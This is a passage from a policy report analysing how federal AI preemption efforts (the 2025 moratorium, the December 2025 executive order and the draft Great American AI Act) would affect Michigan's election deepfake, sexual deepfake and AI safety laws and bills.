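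NTIA has not yet tested that question. It was due to publish the conditions on AI laws by 11 March 2026 but missed the deadline, and it delayed its general guidance on the leftover funds. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators to expect a plan in about two months. In June, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, promised guidance that summer. NTIA had still not published the AI conditions by 29 September, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026).

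As of that date, no state could have lost BEAD money under the order, because NTIA had not set the conditions. States without AI laws were also waiting for the leftover funds. California did have a dispute with the administration when it accepted its BEAD money in November, but the dispute was over the state's net neutrality rules and its rules on which carriers must offer service (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*).

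Michigan's construction money is safer. The restriction does not cover it, and the trade site Broadband Breakfast listed Michigan among the states already building in September. Some of the leftover money will also go toward new construction. NTIA announced that month that it would hold another round of bids to reach previously ineligible homes and businesses, according to *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026).

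The order could eventually affect other grants. It told every federal agency to review its discretionary grants, meaning those where the agency has some choice over who receives the money. Agencies were to determine whether they could require a state, as a condition of a grant, not to pass a conflicting AI law. If a state already had one, they could ask it to sign a binding agreement not to enforce the law while it received the grant. This part of the order does not impose any condition by itself. An agency would first have to decide that it had the legal power to impose one, and then add it to a particular grant.

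### The tasks for the FCC and the FTC

The order directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast networks, to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The FCC's 90-day deadline starts only when the Commerce Department publishes its list, so the delay in publishing the list has held up this part of the order too. The FCC would also have to show that Congress had given it authority over AI models, which are neither telephone services nor broadcasts.

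The FCC had already asked in September 2025 whether state AI laws were holding back the construction of communications networks. State attorneys general responded with two sets of comments, one for wired networks and one for wireless. They complained that the FCC had not defined AI or named any state law it would override, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight. Nessel appears to have joined only the wireless comments. National Law Review's *State AG's Oppose FCC's Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* (2025) lists 23 signers of a December 2025 letter, and Michigan is not among them.

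The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was supposed to explain by 11 March 2026 when federal law on deception preempts state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The FTC (2026) published only a proposed statement, in July, and took public comments until the end of that month. It does not appear to have adopted a final version.

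PPC Land explains the proposal's reasoning in *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*. If a state bans AI results that disadvantage certain groups, a developer might make an accurate model less accurate to avoid liability. If the developer kept advertising the model as accurate, it would be deceiving customers, which federal law prohibits. The FTC argues that a state cannot force a company to break federal law, so federal law overrides the state requirement.

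This argument depends on the developer hiding the change, because a developer that told customers about it could largely avoid the conflict between the two laws. The argument also assumes that preventing discrimination makes a model less accurate, which is not always true. For example, a hiring model trained on biased past decisions might judge applicants more accurately after a correction.

The digital rights group EFF (2026) objected on other grounds. It told the FTC that the proposal exceeded the agency's authority and could not preempt state laws that Congress had not displaced. It also argued that letting the FTC judge which AI outputs are accurate enough would violate the First Amendment. Even a final policy statement would only explain how the FTC interprets the law, and courts could disagree with that interpretation.

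### What the exemptions cover

The order told two White House advisers to draft a recommendation for a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws, and the White House published its framework in March 2026. The exemptions in the order limit only this recommendation. The advisers could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on:

- child safety;
- data centers and other computing infrastructure for AI, apart from general reforms to permitting;
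- a state government's own purchase and use of AI;
- other topics that the administration might add later.

These exemptions do not apply to the task force, the Commerce Department's list, the grant conditions, or the work of the FCC and FTC. The Justice Department could therefore challenge a state's child safety law without breaching the order.

Administration officials described a broader protection. When Trump signed the order, Sacks said of child safety laws, "We're not pushing back on that", Michigan Public reported. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* (2025) that the order did not keep the administration's promises on child safety and data centers. The order's text supports this criticism, although Sacks may have been describing how the administration planned to use its discretion.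 The Minnesota case is imperfect evidence against Sacks, because the state's ban protects adults as well as children.

### Reactions in Michigan

Karen McDonald, then the Oakland County prosecutor and a candidate for the Democratic nomination for attorney general, condemned the order four days after Trump signed it. She said the order "should and will be challenged in court" and would make it easier for technology companies to "rig prices" (Karen McDonald for Michigan, *Karen McDonald Statement Regarding Trump's Anti-Consumer Executive Order to Block State Regulation*, 2025).

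The complaint about prices had little to do with Michigan's AI laws at the time, which dealt with deepfakes. It makes more sense as a warning that the order could discourage states from regulating how companies use AI to set prices. Michigan would also have trouble suing before the Commerce Department has listed one of its laws or NTIA has restricted its funding, because a state normally has to show that it has suffered a concrete injury or is about to.

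Nessel does not appear to have commented publicly on the signed order, and her November 2025 letter to Congress came before it. By contrast, North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, responded the day after the signing. "If Congress wants a national framework for AI, it should pass one", he said in the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Statement on AI Executive Order* (2025).

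Any decision to sue will probably fall to Nessel's successor. Eli Savit, the Washtenaw County prosecutor, won the November 2026 election for attorney general, according to FOX 17's *Democrat Eli Savit to win Michigan's attorney general race, AP projects* (2026). *Michigan's next attorney general plans departure from Washtenaw County Prosecutor's Office* (McNamara, 2026) reported that Savit plans to continue some of the lawsuits against the Trump administration that Nessel joined.

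The Michigan Chamber of Commerce welcomed the order. In *Chamber encouraged by Trump AI order calling for national policy framework* (2025), it said that a federal approach would help the country compete, innovate and attract investment. It warned that without federal action, states would create a patchwork of rules that confused businesses and raised their costs.

### The case for one national rule

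The Michigan Chamber had made the same argument against HB 4668 three months earlier. In *House panel considers sweeping bill to regulate AI* (2025), it called the bill well-intentioned but said that its requirements for developers were burdensome and impractical, and that it wanted Congress to deal with the issue instead. It also feared that the bill would create legal uncertainty for businesses that use open-source AI tools, which anyone can download and adapt, and discourage collaboration on them.

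The concern about businesses using open-source tools is weaker than the concern about conflicting rules. The bill's safety duties apply only to the largest developers, so a Michigan manufacturer that downloaded a model would not have to publish a safety protocol or hire an auditor. It could still be affected indirectly if a large developer stopped releasing open models because of the bill.

The Mackinac Center, which predicts that Michigan's bills would drive developers away, also says that state mandates already put American companies at a disadvantage against foreign competitors and that the bills would add a "Lansing Effect". It also objects that HB 4667, the companion bill on criminal uses of AI, defines AI so broadly that sorting a spreadsheet would count. In the center's view, a business owner convicted of an unrelated minor offence could then face a mandatory eight-year sentence.

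That definition is a serious drafting problem, but Michigan legislators could fix it without a national law. The Mackinac Center's wider argument also differs from the Chamber's, because one strict federal law would end the patchwork that worries the Chamber but still impose the kind of burden the center opposes. The order promises to satisfy both groups with a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

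No such standard exists yet, which is a problem for both groups. The order directs agencies to act against state laws "until such a national standard exists". If the Justice Department persuaded a court to strike down a state's safety law in the meantime, companies there would have one fewer rule to follow, but the country would still lack a common rule. Creating one would take an act of Congress, as some Republicans pointed out. According to Michigan Public, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, wrote that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action" but that Congress could.

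Adam Billen of Encode, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, predicted that the order would make states hesitate to protect their residents for fear of becoming a target, even if judges overturned everything in it. There is little evidence of this in Michigan so far. HB 4668 has stalled in committee, but it was already making little progress before Trump signed the order.

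## What each federal measure would do to Michigan's laws and bills

Of the three federal measures, only the 2025 moratorium would have stopped Michigan from enforcing laws it already has. It would probably have ended fines for unlabelled AI political advertisements, and it might have ended lawsuits by victims of sexual deepfakes. The Great American AI Act would leave those laws in place but override most of HB 4668 if Michigan passed it. The December 2025 order does not void any state law, though it could lead to a federal lawsuit or cost the state grant money.

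The table compares the two measures that would directly preempt state law. For the moratorium, it uses the version the House passed. "Settled" means the wording leaves little room for dispute, and "arguable" means both sides would have a reasonable case.

| Michigan law or bill | 2025 moratorium | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI political advertisements | Probably blocked (arguable) | Allowed (settled) |
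| AI notices in campaign robocalls | Allowed (settled) | Allowed (settled) |
| Election deepfakes: prosecutions | Allowed (settled) | Allowed (settled) |
| Election deepfakes: injunctions | Arguable | Allowed (settled) |
| Sexual deepfakes: prosecutions | Allowed (settled) | Allowed (settled) |
| Sexual deepfakes: victims' lawsuits | Arguable | Allowed (settled) |
| HB 4668: safety protocols | Blocked (settled) | Probably blocked (arguable) |
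| HB 4667: crimes committed with AI | Allowed (settled) | Allowed for use (settled), arguable for development |
| HB 5899: AI in state government | Arguable | Allowed (settled) |
| HB 6392: AI misidentification | Blocked (settled) | Probably allowed (arguable) |

### A campaign advertisement without a label

If a Michigan campaign paid for an online video made mostly with AI and left off the required label, the state could only bring a civil case for a fine. It could not prosecute anyone, with or without the moratorium, because the missing label is a "state civil infraction", which Michigan's *Revised Judicature Act of 1961* defines as an act that "is not a crime".

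The moratorium would have barred that case if the labelling rule counted as "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI systems, as the House text puts it (AGORA, *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201*, 2025). The state would say that the rule regulates advertisers, not AI systems, and the campaign would reply that it applies only when someone uses AI. *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (Cantwell, 2025) supports the campaign's reading, since it lists Arizona's civil penalty for unlabelled election deepfakes among the laws the moratorium would block. Cantwell opposed the moratorium and had reason to read it broadly, but "otherwise regulating" is a broad phrase.

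If the rule did regulate AI, neither of the relevant exceptions would have exempted it. One protected any provision "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty", but omitting the label carries only a fine. A campaign that ignored the court's judgment would commit a misdemeanor, according to FindLaw's *Michigan Compiled Laws, Chapter 600. Revised Judicature Act of 1961 § 600.8827*, but the crime would be disobeying the court, not omitting the label. The other exception, for general laws, required a state to treat AI like other technology with "comparable functions", but Michigan requires no such label when a human editor makes the same video without AI.

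The 2023 labelling act also requires a spoken notice in recorded calls that AI substantially generated, if they expressly support or oppose a candidate or ballot question. The Michigan Legislature made knowingly omitting the notice a misdemeanor punishable by up to 93 days in jail and a $1,000 fine. The moratorium would therefore have let Michigan jail someone over an unlabelled robocall, though it would probably have stopped the state from collecting $250 over an unlabelled video. States could have protected their AI rules by making violations crimes, so a measure meant to lighten regulation would have given them a reason to impose harsher penalties.

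Michigan could prosecute the makers of the video if the video falsely showed an opponent's words or actions and met the other conditions of the election deepfake law. The moratorium would have allowed that prosecution. It might also have allowed a civil suit for an injunction over the same video, but that is less clear. The law allows injunctions "against a person that violates this section", and every violation is a crime, so the state could argue that the exception covered the whole section. The campaign could argue that the exception's words "to the extent" protected only the criminal penalty.

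Under the Great American AI Act, Michigan could enforce all of these rules, because they concern what people do with AI after a company has built it.

### Sexual deepfakes and the Take It Down Act

The Protection from Intimate Deep Fakes Act puts the crime and the victim's civil claim in separate sections. The crime becomes a felony, with up to three years in prison, if the offender posts the image on a website, tries to profit from it or has a previous conviction, among other circumstances listed in the Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 4047* (2025). The moratorium's criminal exception would have covered the criminal provisions.

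The civil claim carries no criminal penalty, so Michigan would have needed another defence for it. The state could have argued that it was treating AI like any comparable technology, because its definition of a deepfake doesn't mention AI. The definition covers realistic fakes that depend substantially on "technical means", which includes a picture someone assembled by hand in photo-editing software. Cantwell expected the moratorium to block victims' lawsuits over AI-generated sexual images, but conceded that a court might spare a similar Washington law as neutral.

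Opponents of the moratorium thought the exception for general laws was worthless. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a paper attacking an earlier version, argued that AI usually replaces a human being, so there is rarely a comparable technology. That objection is weak for fake images, because ordinary editing software can make them too.

The word "and" between the conditions in the House text's exception was a bigger problem. Read literally, the text exempted a general law only if the law's main purpose was also to make AI easier to deploy or adopt, which is true of almost no general law. A court might have rejected this reading because it would leave the exception covering almost nothing, but a defendant would certainly have argued for it.

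The civil claim that victims would have lost lets them recover financial losses, damages for mental anguish, the offender's profits and legal fees. If the offender disobeys a court order to stop, a judge can award the victim up to $1,000 a day.

The federal Take It Down Act would not have replaced that claim, because it gives victims no right to sue the person who made the image. The act makes it a crime to publish real or fake intimate images online without consent, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC enforces this requirement.

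The two laws overlap only in part. If a student makes a fake nude picture of a classmate and keeps it on a phone, Michigan can prosecute if the student should have known that making it would cause harm, but the federal ban on publishing does not apply. If the student posts it, both governments can prosecute, and the platform must take it down on request. Michigan's act does not hold platforms liable for giving access to other people's content, so the federal removal duty adds a protection that Michigan's act lacks. Anyone can obey both laws by not making or publishing the images, so the federal act does not preempt Michigan's.

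Michigan's act also avoids the Justice Department's main complaint about Minnesota's ban on nudification technology, that it could cover a picture of a shirtless man. Michigan's act counts nipples as intimate parts only for women. It also exempts companies whose AI tools are not designed, marketed or deployed for making sexual deepfakes, provided their terms of service prohibit explicit ones. A company that designed a tool for that purpose might argue that Michigan was regulating how it developed its model, which the Great American AI Act would forbid. That argument would probably fail because liability under Michigan's act depends on creating or spreading an image.

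### A developer without a safety protocol

Suppose Michigan has enacted HB 4668 and a company that meets its spending thresholds publishes no safety protocol. The moratorium would clearly have stopped the attorney general from suing, because the bill applies only to AI developers, requires documents from them, and imposes only civil penalties.

The Great American AI Act would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026). States could still regulate how companies distribute and offer AI products and how people use them, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains. HB 4668 covers both kinds of activity, since its definition of critical risk refers to a developer's "development, storage, or deployment" of a model.

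The company would point out that the protocol must explain how it tests its models and protects them from theft, even before release. The attorney general would point to the parts about releasing models and responding to dangers afterwards. The company would probably win on the main duty. A court might still let Michigan enforce the parts about deployment, but a protocol that left out testing would be of little use to the public. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, expects the draft to have its greatest effect on the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which closely resemble HB 4668.

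HB 4668's whistleblower protections have a better chance of surviving because they regulate how a company treats its employees, although they apply only to AI developers and only to reports of critical risks.

The moratorium would have left this company with no duty to publish a protocol, but the Great American AI Act would probably require something similar. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. They would have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could seek injunctions.

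These rules are stricter than HB 4668 for the largest companies. Michigan's auditors would check whether a company had followed its own protocol. The federal auditors would also judge whether the protocol was good enough, and would conduct audits every six months instead of once a year.

Start-ups are the exception because HB 4668 counts spending on computing power, while the federal draft counts revenue. A well-funded company with no product could spend $100 million on computing and earn almost nothing. Michigan's bill would require a protocol from that company. The federal draft would not, and it would probably stop Michigan from requiring one for three years. Even the draft's lighter duties apply only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue.

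The federal draft poses a smaller problem for HB 4667, the companion bill on criminal uses of AI. Unlike the moratorium, the draft has no general exception for criminal laws, according to its sponsors' summary. A developer could therefore challenge the part of HB 4667 that punishes building an AI system to commit a crime, but Michigan could still enforce the part that punishes using one.

### What the December 2025 order changes

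Michigan's laws remain enforceable under the order. The Justice Department's task force has been in place since 9 January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). But without the Commerce Department's list, the wording of the order is the best guide to which Michigan laws it might target.

None of Michigan's laws makes AI models "alter their truthful outputs", so the department would have no reason to list any of them on that ground. The advertising label requirement could count as an unconstitutional disclosure rule if a campaign is one of the "AI developers or deployers" that the order mentions but does not define. The sexual deepfake act might not qualify as an AI law, since it does not mention AI.

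HB 4668 is a more obvious target because it would require developers to publish their risk assessments. But the order, as printed in the Federal Register, tells the department to review "existing" state laws, so the department cannot list the bill unless Michigan passes it. Conditions on other federal grants could affect the bill sooner, because a requirement of "not enacting" conflicting AI laws would give Michigan a reason to abandon it before a final vote.

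### Free speech and Section 230

Michigan's election deepfake law could fail in court even without a new federal measure. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a federal judge in California struck down a state law that let people sue over deceptive election deepfakes, finding that it restricted more political speech than the First Amendment allows. Michigan's law is narrower because it requires an intent to change votes through deception and exempts anything with a proper disclaimer. But violators can be jailed, which gives a court good reason to examine the law closely.

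An older decision, *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016), matters more in Michigan because it binds the federal trial courts there. In that case the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states, struck down Ohio's ban on false statements about candidates. The court criticised Ohio for covering trivial falsehoods and failing to screen out frivolous complaints. Michigan's law, by contrast, covers only fakes likely to change votes, and a judge must check that any request for an injunction isn't frivolous before the defendant has to respond. Those differences give the state a reasonable defence, but the result is hard to predict.

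The sexual deepfake act is probably safer. The Illinois Supreme Court in *People v. Austin* (2019) and the Minnesota Supreme Court in *State v. Casillas* (2020) upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, and a fake can do similar harm. Punishing someone for making a fake they never show to anyone is harder to justify, and neither case involved that.

HB 4668 could face a free-speech challenge too. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California blocked part of a law that made social media companies report how they moderate controversial content. AI developers could argue that the Michigan bill likewise forces them to publish opinions on a disputed subject. The state would answer that safety test results are much more factual than a company's views on hate speech.

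Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. The California judge relied on it in 2025 to strike down another state law, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. That ruling poses little threat to Michigan's laws. The state's sexual deepfake act exempts platforms that carry other people's content, and its election law applies to distributors only if they know the material is false and intend to deceive voters. HB 4668 regulates developers' own safety practices, so Section 230 would be a poor defence against it.

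### Other bills in the 2025–2026 session

HB 5899 would create a board to oversee AI in state government and a pilot program for state agencies. Republican Jaime Greene introduced it in April 2026 with one Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. A House committee approved it on 19 May and sent it to the Rules Committee. It was still there in November, according to MichiganVotes' *2026 House Bill 5899* (2026).

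Cantwell believed that the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing rules on their own purchase and use of commercial AI. Michigan would have had an unusual defence for HB 5899, because the moratorium exempted laws that mainly help people adopt AI. A pilot program fits that description well, but a board that restricted agencies' use of AI to protect privacy might not.

Democrat Brenda Carter introduced HB 6392 on 24 September 2026, and it went to the House Judiciary Committee. The bill would make the provider of an AI tool pay for any injury or property damage that results when the tool misidentifies a person or vehicle and the police act on the mistake, according to the bill-tracking site Amendment. The provider would be liable even if it had been careful. The moratorium would have blocked the bill because it singles out AI for extra civil liability. The Great American AI Act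 would probably allow it, since the harm comes from police using a finished product. A provider could object that the only way to avoid paying would be to develop a more accurate model.

Whether Michigan could enforce rules on chatbots for minors would depend even more on their wording. The moratorium had no exception for child safety, so it would have blocked these rules unless they carried criminal penalties. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports the Great American AI Act, said it preserves "the ability of states and parents to protect children" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The act would probably allow Michigan to require age checks before a child can open a chatbot. If Michigan instead told companies to retrain their models to refuse certain conversations with children, the companies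 could argue that the state was regulating development.

### Did federal pressure slow Michigan's bills?

There is little sign that the moratorium held back Michigan's sexual deepfake bills, which moved forward while Congress was still considering it. The legislature's analysts finished a summary for a Michigan Senate committee on 9 June 2025 (Michigan Legislature, *Protect. from Intimate Deepfake Act; Enact*, 2025), four days after US senators published their version of the moratorium. State lawmakers kept the civil claim in the bill even though the moratorium might have made it unenforceable.

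The timing does not suggest that federal pressure stalled HB 4668, though it is the bill most likely to have been affected. It stalled in September 2025, after the moratorium had failed and two months before House leaders in Washington tried to revive preemption in the defense bill. The order may have made legislators more reluctant to take HB 4668 up again in 2026, though none appears to have said so publicly. The Michigan Chamber's opposition could also have had some influence, but it came before the order.

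Divided government is a better explanation. Republicans have controlled the state House and Democrats the Senate since January 2025, and few bills of any kind have become law. The sexual deepfake act, signed in late August 2025, was the eleventh public act of the year. In 2023, when Democrats controlled both chambers, the election deepfake law was the 265th public act by the end of November.

Michigan legislators also kept introducing AI bills after the order, including HB 5899 from a Republican. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warnings. HB 4667, HB 4668, HB 5899 and HB 6392 will lapse at the end of December unless they become law first.
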